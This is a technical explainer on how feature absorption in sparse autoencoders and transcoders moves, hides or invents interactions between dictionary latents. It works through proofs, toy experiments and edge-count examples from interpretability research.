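# Feature absorption and the interactions it moves or hides between dictionary latents

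## Latents, interactions and what an edge count measures

A large language model turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, which its layers change until the model can predict the next token. Researchers call the list at a given layer the token's activation. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out from activations and weights how a model arrives at its output. Single entries of the list are poor units for this because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than the list has entries, so each concept gets a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap.

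A feature is a concept that the model itself represents, such as "this word starts with S". Researchers can't read features directly from a model, so they estimate them with a sparse dictionary, a large set of learned units (latents) of which only a few are active on any one token. They then count the connections between latents and treat a low count as a sign that the computation is simple. The count depends on how the dictionary divides the model's features among its latents and on what the researchers accept as a connection.

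### From an activation to latents and back

The most common kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It consists of an encoder and a decoder, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define for an activation x as follows:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Each latent has an encoder direction, which is one row of the encoder matrix, and a decoder direction, which is one column of the decoder matrix. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation x with the latent's encoder direction and adds a bias. The function σ then sets the result to zero if it is too small, and the output is the latent's activation. To reconstruct x, the decoder multiplies each decoder direction by its latent's activation and adds up the results. Training rewards a reconstruction close to x and penalises active latents. A latent's two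 directions can come to differ during training, so it may respond to one direction in x and add a different one to the reconstruction.

A dictionary's width is the number of latents it has, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. For Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues released SAEs with widths from about 16,000 to 1,000,000 and target L0 values from 10 to 150. At the largest width and the highest L0, about one latent in 6,700 is active on a typical token.

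Researchers choose a dictionary's width before training, so it doesn't estimate how many features the model has. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite a Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary with 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were ever active. Neither figure is a count of features. McDougall and colleagues call the learned unit a "latent" to distinguish it from the feature it may or may not match. Other groups use "feature" for both, which matters when comparing their counts.

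Changing a dictionary's width also changes what individual latents stand for. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) first described feature splitting, in which several more specific latents in a wider dictionary replace one latent in a narrower dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a dictionary of width 16,000 for the small open model Gemma-2-2B. Latent 7112 is active on lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on uppercase "L", where one might expect a single latent for "starts with L". A classifier recognised words starting with L clearly better when it used both latents than when it used only one.

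Chanin and colleagues do not regard such a split as a problem for interpretation, because both latents are easy to find. But the split does affect the edge count. If a later latent depends on "starts with L", a dictionary with one L latent yields one edge and a dictionary with two yields two, although the model is the same. A split also need not reflect a finer distinction in the model. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two true features. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best two-latent dictionary.

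### What a transcoder adds

An SAE describes an activation at one place in the model. To trace a computation, a researcher also needs to know how latents at one place affect latents further on. Between the two there is usually an MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of each layer that transforms every token's activation separately through thousands of nonlinear neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this is an obstacle because the effect of a latent before the MLP on a latent after it depends on the state of all those neurons, and so on the input. If an experiment on one sentence shows that a latent for Polish surnames activates some later latent, the researcher still doesn't know whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish latent would have that effect in another sentence.

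A transcoder has the same two equations as an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. Every part of the model adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which later parts take as input. When transcoders replace the MLPs, an earlier latent adds its decoder direction to this sum, and a later latent's encoder takes a dot product with the sum. The direct path between the two latents is linear if the researcher also holds fixed the attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens.

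However, the connections are properties of the transcoder that replaces the MLP. As Shi and colleagues point out, they are properties of the original model only as far as the transcoder approximates the MLP well, and no one has derived a bound on how the approximation error affects the connections.

### Three meanings of "interaction"

A virtual weight is the strength of the connection between two latents regardless of input. For an earlier latent s with decoder direction d and a later latent t with encoder direction e, it is the dot product

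$$V_{s \to t} = d_s \cdot e_t$$

Anyone with the transcoder's weights can compute a virtual weight without running the model on any text. That makes virtual weights attractive for general claims, but they have a serious weakness, called interference. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that millions of latents share one residual stream, so all of them have some connection to each other, and two latents that are never active together can have a large virtual weight. For a latent that promotes the names of games in an 18-layer model, many of the strongest virtual weights led to latents with no clear relation to games. The list became much easier to interpret when the researchers multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly the two latents are active together on real text. However, some extremely small weights then ranked high, so the new order depended heavily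 on the co-activation statistics and less on the weights.

An attribution is what one latent contributes to another on a particular input. It is the earlier latent's activation times the weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \, V_{s \to t}$$

If the virtual weight is 0.5 and the earlier latent's activation is 4, the attribution is 2, and it is 0 when the earlier latent is inactive. The formula covers only the direct path at a single token. Ameisen and colleagues add the paths that run through attention from one token to another, holding the attention patterns at their values for that prompt. With these paths included, a later latent's total input before its threshold is the sum of its incoming attributions, apart from constant terms. A positive attribution raises this input but doesn't guarantee that the latent fires.

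A joint effect is something that two latents do together and that neither does alone. Write g for a number that describes the model's behaviour, such as its preference for the right answer over a wrong one. The joint effect of latents i and j is

$$\Delta_{ij} = g(i,j) - g(i) - g(j) + g(\text{neither})$$

where the brackets show whose contributions remain in the activation. Suppose that i and j each contribute 2 to a later latent that needs at least 3 to fire. Alone, each has no effect at all. Together they give it an activation of 4, and measured on that activation the joint effect is 4. There are two attributions in this example, one from i and one from j, but no connection between i and j themselves, and neither attribution reveals that the later latent needs both.

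In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how much latents interact in trained models. For each prompt they took the 16 most active latents of an SAE, kept or removed 384 random subsets of them, and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They then fitted a model that adds up the latents' individual effects and measured how much variation it left unexplained. The median unexplained share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, though it was often small. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B it was about 2%. Adding terms for pairs of latents improved the ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 settings tested, but only raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. A graph of single effects therefore leaves out little on these simple tasks. Pair terms helped much more when the researchers combined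 steering directions on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, where they raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78.

The dictionary itself can also model joint effects. The decoder in *PolySAE* (2026) has extra terms for pairs and triples of latents, so the dictionary learns the strength of a combination. In the triples that *PolySAE* examined, the third latent typically narrowed the meaning of the pair.

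### How an interaction becomes an edge

All three quantities are numerical, so counting edges requires a rule for which connections to include. An edge is usually a connection whose size passes a threshold. The table gives the number of candidate edges for each quantity. For virtual weights and attributions, the candidates are pairs of latents from two dictionaries at different layers, which the table assumes have equal width. For joint effects, they are pairs of latents within one dictionary.

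| Interaction | What an edge stands for | Candidates at width 16,000 | Candidates at width 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | A directed connection, the same for every input | 256 million | 1 trillion |
| Attribution | A directed connection on one input | 10,000 per token if L0 is 100 | 10,000 per token if L0 is 100 |
| Joint effect | An undirected pair | about 128 million | about 500 billion |

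The number of candidates for attribution depends on L0, not on width, because an inactive latent contributes nothing and an attribution graph excludes inactive targets. The number still grows quickly when a graph covers many layers and tokens. Ameisen and colleagues report millions of edges for short prompts, and tens of thousands after pruning.

Without a threshold, the count would be almost uninformative. Two directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are hardly ever exactly perpendicular, so nearly every virtual weight is nonzero and the total is roughly the square of the width. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, had the same problem when measuring a related quantity, how fast a latent after an MLP changes with a latent before it. Their method doesn't produce exact zeros among active latents, so they report the share of values above a cut-off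 such as 0.01.

A threshold also has to be strict in proportion to the number of candidate pairs. If one unrelated pair in a thousand passes by chance, comparing two dictionaries of width 16,000 produces about 256,000 spurious edges, and comparing two of width 1,000,000 produces about a billion.

Researchers set the cut-off in different ways, so their edge counts are not directly comparable. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops every edge whose attribution is smaller than a fixed constant. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits the number of latents instead, keeping only the 7,500 most influential, in part because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) removed edges from a small image classifier for as long as its accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original, and found that 25 edges between each pair of layers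 were enough. This last rule has the clearest meaning, but it holds only for the task used to measure accuracy.

Using a size threshold to remove interference assumes that real connections are larger. Shi and colleagues describe work by Olah and colleagues (2025) that casts doubt on this. For one latent in a one-layer language model, the real connections and the interference overlapped in size, and in a toy model with the same overlap, no threshold could separate them. Olah and colleagues labelled their report low-confidence, but if they are right, raising the threshold removes real edges along with false ones.

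### Why researchers count edges

Counting edges is useful because a part is easier to understand when it depends on few others. Farnik and colleagues compare a computer function that takes 5 arguments with one that takes 32,000. A person can reason about the first, but the second is nearly hopeless to understand even if every argument has a clear name. An explanation therefore needs both interpretable latents and few connections between them.

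Some evidence suggests that sparse connections reflect what a model has learned. Farnik and colleagues applied their method to trained language models and to copies with random weights, and found far fewer large connections in the trained ones. The effect was weaker with ordinary SAEs, whose training doesn't encourage sparse connections. The number of edges a researcher finds therefore depends partly on how the dictionary was trained.

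Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, do not use dictionaries. They train small models in which most weights are exactly zero and each nonzero weight is an edge. Their main measure of interpretability is the average number of edges in the smallest circuit that performs a task. Their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same training loss. In one circuit, four components choose the right closing quotation mark for a piece of text. These components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9. Gao and colleagues still call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and a researcher spent about a day on each circuit to check that they understood it.

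Dictionary-based counts also depend on the assumption that a latent is active whenever its concept is present. Chanin and colleagues found that this assumption often fails. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a latent that looks like a detector for "starts with S" is inactive on the word "short". A latent for "short" is active instead, and its decoder direction includes the "starts with S" direction. They named this feature absorption and traced it to the pressure during training to keep few latents active. If the model uses the first letter of "short" in a later step, the connection starts at the "short" latent. Anyone who counts edges therefore needs to know how many connections have moved to another latent in this way and how many are missing from the count.

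## How training for sparsity lets a specific latent absorb a general one

Every activation that contains the feature "short" also contains "starts with S", but "starts with S" often occurs without "short". The general feature is the parent and the specific one is the child. A dictionary with one clean latent for each must activate both on the word "short", which adds to the training penalty for active latents. Absorption avoids part of this penalty without harming the reconstruction, because the child never occurs without the parent. Chanin and colleagues gave a short proof of this argument and tested it on artificial data.

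### The proof

Let $f_1$ be the direction of the parent feature and $f_2$ the direction of the child. The proof assumes that these directions are perpendicular unit vectors and that each feature is either absent or present at strength 1. Since the child never occurs without the parent, only three inputs are possible: neither feature, the parent alone ($f_1$), or both ($f_1 + f_2$).

The dictionary has one latent for each feature. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's direction the child's latent has taken over. With e for encoder directions and d for decoder directions, the two latents are

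$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2 \qquad d_1 = f_1$$

$$e_2 = f_2 \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

At δ = 0 there is no absorption, and each latent reads and writes its own feature. At δ = 1 absorption is complete, so the child's latent writes both directions and the parent's encoder subtracts the child's direction. This subtraction cancels the parent latent's activation whenever the child feature is present. The table shows each latent's activation on the three inputs.

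| Input | Parent's latent | Child's latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_1$ | 1 | 0 | $f_1$ |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | 1 − δ | 1 | $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ, so the reconstruction error gives training no reason to prefer one value over another. The sparsity penalty does. In its most common form, called L1, it is proportional to the sum of the activations. That sum is 2 − δ when both features are present and 1 when only the parent is. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of both and $p_{10}$ the probability of the parent alone, the average cost is

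$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

The sparsity penalty falls steadily as δ rises. In the toy model that Chanin and colleagues trained, the parent occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20. Full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 to 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. The reduction equals the probability of the child, so it is larger when the child is more frequent.

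The proof leaves the length of the decoder directions free, so it slightly understates the sparsity penalty under absorption. At δ = 1 the child's decoder is $f_1 + f_2$, which has length √2. Many training methods fix every decoder direction at length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making activations smaller and decoders longer. Under this constraint, the child's latent must have an activation of √2, about 1.41, to write both features in full. This is still less than the total of 2 for separate latents, and the average penalty in the toy model falls from 0.30 to about 0.27. For δ between 0 and 1, the penalty on a child input is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which decreases steadily as δ increases.

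If the penalty is on the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations, only full absorption reduces it. Both latents are active on a child input until δ reaches 1, when the number of active latents falls by one.

The argument also applies to a transcoder, as long as each feature contributes a fixed direction to the MLP's output. This is because the argument doesn't require a latent to write the same direction that it reads.

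### What training produces on artificial data

The toy model has four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. One occurs on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at strength 1. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million such inputs. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one with its own latent.

They then made a single change, restricting one of the rarer features to inputs that contained the common one while keeping it on 5% of inputs overall. The trained SAE matched the absorbed solution in the proof. The parent's latent wrote the parent's direction correctly but did not activate when the child was present, and the child's latent wrote both directions. The two unrelated features still had perfect latents. Since the dictionary had as many latents as there were features, a shortage of latents can't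 explain the result.

Absorption also occurs without an explicit sparsity penalty. A BatchTopK dictionary limits activity by keeping only the largest activations in each batch of inputs, on average k per input. Chanin and colleagues trained one with k = 2 on 12 features. The parent occurred on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15%. The parent's and child's latents showed clear absorption because of the limit. An average input contains 2.14 features, so representing each with a separate latent would slightly exceed k. Full absorption lowers the average number of active latents needed to 1.90.

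Sharing weights between encoder and decoder removes absorption in the toy model. In the absorbed solution, the parent's latent reads $f_1 - f_2$ but writes $f_1$, and the child's latent reads $f_2$ but writes $f_1 + f_2$. An SAE with tied weights cannot represent this solution because each latent reads and writes along the same direction, and it recovers the parent and the child correctly. It also recovers them in a harder version with ten features in nine dimensions, where the directions have to overlap, but the reconstruction is no longer perfect. These results are for artificial data only. Tying is also not a natural option for transcoders, because their encoder reads the MLP's input while their decoder writes its output.

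### Partial absorption

Features in a real model probably vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1, the parent's latent stayed weakly active on many child inputs, where before it had been inactive on all of them. They call this partial absorption. They found it again when they kept all strengths at 1 but let the child occur without the parent 5% of the time. The table gives sample activations from both experiments.

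| Experiment | Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child has the parent 95% of the time | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

The first experiment fits the proof's formulas with δ at about 0.78 and decoders of length 1. The child's latent adds a fixed mixture of the parent's and child's directions, so whenever the child is present, it contributes about 0.78 of the parent's direction, however strong the parent is on that input. The parent's latent adds the rest: 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the strength is 0.75, the child's latent already contributes slightly too much. The parent's latent can't subtract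 the excess because activations can't be negative, so its activation is zero.

Partial absorption still gives a lower sparsity penalty than separate latents. When both features have strength 1, the activations add up to 1.49 instead of 2. Checking whether the parent's latent is active isn't enough to rule out absorption. In this example the latent is active, but at less than a quarter of the parent's true strength, which shrinks any attribution calculated from it.

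In the second experiment, the child's latent still adds roughly 0.3 of the parent's direction when the child occurs without the parent, so the reconstruction is wrong by that amount. This error partly offsets the reduction in sparsity loss on the other 95% of child inputs, and training produced mild absorption, with the parent's latent at 0.67. In a similar pair of runs, a fourfold increase in the sparsity penalty stopped the parent's latent from firing at all when both features were present. Absorption can therefore happen without a strict hierarchy if two features usually occur together.

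### What the proof leaves open

The proof compares dictionaries that differ only in δ and shows that the loss falls as absorption increases. Some other arrangement of latents could have an even lower loss, so Chanin and colleagues conclude that training favours absorption only if the SAE learns, or has to take, the forms in the proof. The proof also assumes perpendicular features, a strict hierarchy, no bias terms, and other latents that already represent every other feature perfectly.

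A more general result removes several of these assumptions. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, whatever data it represents, when the decoders have length 1 and the penalty is L1. One condition limits the angle between two latents' decoder directions. Let $z_c$ be the activation of the child's latent, $\bar z_c$ its average, and θ the angle between the two decoders. In the case of a pair, −cos θ must lie within the range of

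$$\frac{z_c - \bar z_c}{|\min(z_c - \bar z_c)|}$$

over the inputs on which the parent's latent is inactive. If the child's latent is active only when the parent's is, then $z_c$ is zero on all those inputs and the expression always equals −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which means that the two latents have the same direction. So no optimal dictionary contains a clean parent latent and a clean child latent with different directions, no matter how the model arranges the features.

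A dictionary can avoid the conflict in two ways. In feature splitting, no general latent remains. In absorption, one remains but is inactive on the absorbed children, so "starts with S" becomes "starts with S, except for the words that have their own latent". For this reason, Dorrell regards absorption as a form of splitting. Partial absorption also passes the test if the parent's latent is inactive on at least some child inputs, as it was at a strength of 0.75.

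Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. On text like the SAE's training data, none of the roughly 14 million pairs among about 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated it. Violations appeared on French, German and computer code, and they tended to be hierarchical. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words was active every time a latent for words like "as" was. The absence of parent-child pairs among a dictionary's latents is therefore no evidence that the model lacks hierarchies, since training would remove such pairs anyway. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they apply to an idealised dictionary that can choose the best activations for each input, whereas a real SAE must compute them with its encoder.

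Training may also fail to reach an optimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, cites a proof that with two nested features, the best idealised dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the sum of parent and child, as in full absorption. He trained SAEs on 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with the share of nested pairs ranging from none to all. In 200 training runs, no SAE recovered all the features, and no latent met his criterion for merging two features. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure had the same outcome. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their latents were not close to any true feature, and at least ten times as many were active as should have been.

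This is weak evidence against absorption, because the SAEs failed just as badly when no features were nested. They may have failed because they were the basic type, with an L1 penalty and no later refinements. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested several types on 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. By Plascencia's similarity standard, the basic type recovered none of the features, while a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of active latents, recovered 85%. Plascencia's runs still show that a proof about the dictionary with the lowest training loss can't establish what a particular trained dictionary contains.

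Tang and colleagues also offer a different explanation of absorption, in which training gets stuck. They analyse only the reconstruction error, for inputs so sparse that features mostly occur one at a time. They prove that if one latent could respond to all breeds of dog, a dictionary can also have one latent for border collies and another for the remaining breeds. They link such arrangements to points where changing only the encoder, or only the decoder, no longer reduces the error, even though a better solution exists. Gradient descent, the usual training method, can stop at these points.

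The two explanations suggest different remedies. If absorption occurs because training gets stuck, better optimisation should reduce it. If absorption gives a lower loss, better optimisation should produce it more reliably, and only changing the objective or the form of the dictionary would help. The toy experiments support the second explanation, at least for strict hierarchies: the SAE recovered every feature when the features were independent, but under a hierarchy it learned the solution that the proof shows has the lower loss. Tang and colleagues show that there are points where training can stop, but not how often a hierarchy causes it to stop there.

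### A second meaning of "absorption"

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word for nearly the opposite outcome, in which a single parent latent replaces the latents of its children. In their model a family of features, such as apple, banana and pear, shares a parent direction v of length 1. Each child adds a component of size α in a direction of its own. Suppose that k children are present at once and each active latent costs λ. Separate latents for the children reconstruct the input perfectly at a cost of λk. A single parent latent costs only λ but loses every child's own component, which adds a squared error of α²k. The parent latent is cheaper when λ is above

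$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three children present and α = 0.5, the threshold for λ is 0.25 × 3 / 2 = 0.375. At λ = 0.5, using three child latents gives a loss of 1.5 and using the parent latent gives 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, so the parent replaces the children. With only one child present, the parent latent never gives a lower loss, because it saves no latents and adds an error. This kind of absorption therefore requires several children in the same activation, whereas the kind that Chanin and colleagues describe needs only one and loses no information about it.

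On artificial data, a direct comparison of the two costs matched the predicted threshold to within 15% in all 30 settings. Trained TopK dictionaries came close in 12 of 16. For Pythia-160m, a small open language model, Zhang and colleagues measured how much better a dictionary's decoder directions match a family's parent than its children, a gap that should be larger where the predicted threshold is lower. The correlation between the gap and the threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11, and on new families it was −0.61 and −0.91. They developed this measure only after their preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, when their prediction required −0.6 or lower. The results on new families support a link between the threshold and the structure of the dictionary, but only for one small model and with a different measure at each layer.

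Zhang and colleagues distinguish their meaning of "absorption" from the earlier one and note that their threshold doesn't predict when a latent will skip some cases it should cover. From here on, "absorption" has only Chanin and colleagues' meaning and includes partial absorption.

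## Working out where an interaction goes after absorption

Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption makes sparse circuits harder to find, because describing the model's behaviour may take far more latents than expected. They do not calculate the effect on individual edges, but it can be calculated from the weights in their proof. The resulting formulas are derived from that proof, not measured in a trained model. A few measurements indicate where the formulas hold and where they fail.

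In the proof, the parent's latent reads $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and writes $f_1$, while the child's latent reads $f_2$ and writes $f_2 + \delta f_1$. Absorption therefore changes only the direction the parent's latent reads and the direction the child's latent writes, so edges out of the parent's latent and edges into the child's latent keep their virtual weights. For a transcoder, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are directions in the MLP's input for incoming edges, and the matching directions in its output for outgoing edges.

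### Edges out of the two latents

Take a later latent t whose encoder reads $\alpha f_1 + \beta f_2$. Here α is how strongly the parent feature drives the target, and β is how strongly the child feature does. The virtual weights from the two latents are

$$V_{1 \to t} = \alpha \qquad V_{2 \to t} = \beta + \delta\alpha$$

When the child is present, the parent's latent has an activation of 1 − δ and the child's latent has an activation of 1. The attributions are then

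$$A_{1 \to t} = (1-\delta)\,\alpha \qquad A_{2 \to t} = \beta + \delta\alpha$$

The parent's and child's contributions add up to α + β whatever the value of δ. The target receives the same input as before, so its activation can't be used to detect that δα has moved from the parent's latent to the child's.

The total stays the same because the attributions of all latents onto a target add up to the dot product of the reconstruction with the target's encoder direction. Any two dictionaries that produce the same reconstruction therefore give every target the same total, and can differ only in how they divide it among latents.

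The table compares four targets. The first number in each cell belongs to the parent's latent and the second to the child's.

| What the target reads | Virtual weights, no absorption | Virtual weights, full absorption | Attributions on a child input, no absorption | Attributions on a child input, full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only, $f_1$ | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Child only, $f_2$ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
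| Both, $f_1 + f_2$ | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Parent minus child, $f_1 - f_2$ | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Without absorption, these four targets have six nonzero virtual weights. With full absorption they still have six, but one is new and one has disappeared, so a researcher who counts virtual weights would see no change. On a child input such as the word "short", the number of edges falls from six to three, and a researcher who counts edges there would conclude that the computation had become half as complicated.

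The last row is the most damaging. A target that reads $f_1 - f_2$ responds to words that start with S but not to "short". The model has two real interactions, one that excites the target and one that inhibits it. Under full absorption, the "short" latent writes both directions in equal amounts and the target's encoder cancels them, so no edge remains on that word. Removing the "short" latent doesn't reveal the inhibition either, because both directions disappear together and the target's input is still zero. The cancellation doesn't have to be exact. With a threshold of τ, the edge disappears whenever β is within τ of −α.

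The word "short" is a measured case of the first row. In the Gemma-2-2B dictionary where Chanin and colleagues found it, the decoder of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, which is the one a linear classifier finds for "starts with S". That is about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but the "short" latent's activation is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount of the probe direction. Chanin and colleagues then set each latent to zero and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. The "short" latent had an effect above 6, and every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they first removed the probe direction from the "short" latent's contribution, its effect almost vanished. For this behaviour β is therefore close to zero, and nearly the whole effect comes from the absorbed direction.

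These numbers also reveal a difference between virtual weights and attributions. For a target that reads only the probe direction, the virtual weight from the "short" latent is about a fifth of the weight from the main latent, while the attribution is about the same. A threshold at half the main latent's weight would drop the relocated edge, although it carries the full effect on this word. The proof understates this problem. If decoders have length 1, the child's virtual weight becomes

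$$V_{2 \to t} = \frac{\beta + \delta\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}$$

For α = 1, β = 0 and full absorption, this is 0.71 rather than a fifth. A real latent for "short" probably also represents much else about the word, so the first letter makes up a smaller share of its decoder.

### Edges into the two latents

Now take an earlier latent s that writes $\gamma f_1 + \eta f_2$. Its virtual weights onto the parent's and child's latents are

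$$V_{s \to 1} = \gamma - \delta\eta \qquad V_{s \to 2} = \eta$$

A source that writes only the parent feature has η = 0 and keeps its edge to the parent's latent. A source that writes both features equally has γ = η, so its edge shrinks as δ rises and disappears at δ = 1. An example is an early latent for the word "short" that supplies both the word's identity and its first letter. At δ = 1, the model still derives "starts with S" from this word, but the dictionary has no connection for that step.

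A source that writes only the child feature has γ = 0. Without absorption it has no edge to the parent's latent, but with absorption it gains a negative edge of size δη. This edge encodes the exception in "starts with S, except short". Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a latent for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. An earlier latent that writes "New York" would have a negative weight onto this latent. This suppression exists only in the dictionary, and the model does not suppress the idea of a U.S. city when the text mentions New York.

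On a single input, full absorption hides this negative edge because the parent's latent is inactive, and an attribution graph leaves out inactive targets. Under partial absorption, the latent can stay active, so the edge appears. Suppose one source writes the parent feature at strength 1 and another writes the child feature at strength 1, with δ = 0.78 as in the toy experiment. The parent's latent receives +1 from the first source and −0.78 from the second, so its activation is 0.22. In a clean dictionary, it would receive only the edge from the first source.

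The size of such negative weights in trained dictionaries is less certain. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the encoder directions of a child's latent and its parent's latent were nearly perpendicular, whereas in the proof at δ = 1 their cosine similarity is −0.71. One possible reason for the difference is that a parent has many absorbing latents. If the parent's encoder subtracted 79 separate child directions equally, its cosine similarity with each would be only −0.11.

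TopK dictionaries depart further from the proof. In those that keep 20 latents per token (K = 20), the parent's latent still had a positive score on 85–96% of the tokens where only a child's latent fired. Other latents scored higher, so the dictionary set the parent's latent to zero. No edge between two latents can represent this, because the cut-off depends on the scores of all the others.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often this kind of competition matters. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers, setting one earlier latent to zero changed which latents the later SAE selected in 74–89% of cases. When the selection changed, latents that entered or left it accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection fixed, so it predicts no change for a latent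 that enters. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, which keep every latent with a positive score, latents that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change.

Removing "short" from an earlier layer could therefore reactivate "starts with S" at the next layer, even though no edge would predict it. But a small change would rarely be enough, because in the Gemma dictionaries with K of 80 or more, the silent parent's latent had a median rank between 500 and 2,900, far below the cut-off.

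### When both layers absorb the same feature

Researchers often connect dictionaries at two layers that both represent the same general feature. Suppose that the model carries "starts with S" and "short" forward unchanged, and that absorption has strength δ in the earlier dictionary and ε in the later one. The virtual weight from each latent to its own counterpart is 1, and the weight from the earlier parent's latent to the later child's latent is 0. The remaining weight runs from the earlier child's latent to the later parent's latent:

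$$(f_2 + \delta f_1) \cdot (f_1 - \varepsilon f_2) = \delta - \varepsilon$$

If the two dictionaries absorb equally, this weight is zero and all four virtual weights match those of two clean dictionaries. There is still one fewer edge on the word "short" because both parent latents are inactive.

If only the earlier dictionary absorbs, an edge of +1 runs from "short" to "starts with S". This edge looks as if the model computes the first letter from the word, but the model is only carrying forward information it already had. If only the later dictionary absorbs, the edge is −1 and looks like inhibition. An edge between a specific and a general latent can therefore result solely from a difference between the two dictionaries' training runs.

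### A worked count

Suppose a parent feature is present on 10% of tokens, always at strength 1, and drives one later latent with weight 1. A dictionary without absorption has one edge between them, with a mean attribution of 0.10 over all tokens. Now suppose the latents for three words absorb the parent completely. Each word makes up 1% of tokens and affects the later latent only through the parent feature. The parent's latent then fires on the remaining 7% of tokens, and the single edge becomes four, with mean attributions of 0.07, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

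A threshold of 0.02 keeps the first edge and drops the other three. The count is again one, as in the clean dictionary, but 30% of the effect is missing. The edge count alone doesn't measure how much of the effect the remaining edges carry.

The answer also depends on how the researcher averages over text. Ameisen and colleagues define two averages. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the mean attribution over all tokens, counting only tokens on which the target is active. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) weights each token by the target's activation:

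$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{s \to t} = \frac{E[f_s f_t]}{E[f_t]}\,V_{s \to t}$$

where E is the average over tokens. The table applies both to the example, assuming that the target has an activation of 1 whenever the parent feature is present.

| Measure | Clean dictionary's edge | Parent's latent | Each word's latent | Edges above 0.02 after absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
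| ERA | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1 |
| TWERA | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Attribution on any other word with the parent feature | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attribution on one of the three words | 1 | 0 | 1 for that word, 0 for the others | 1 |

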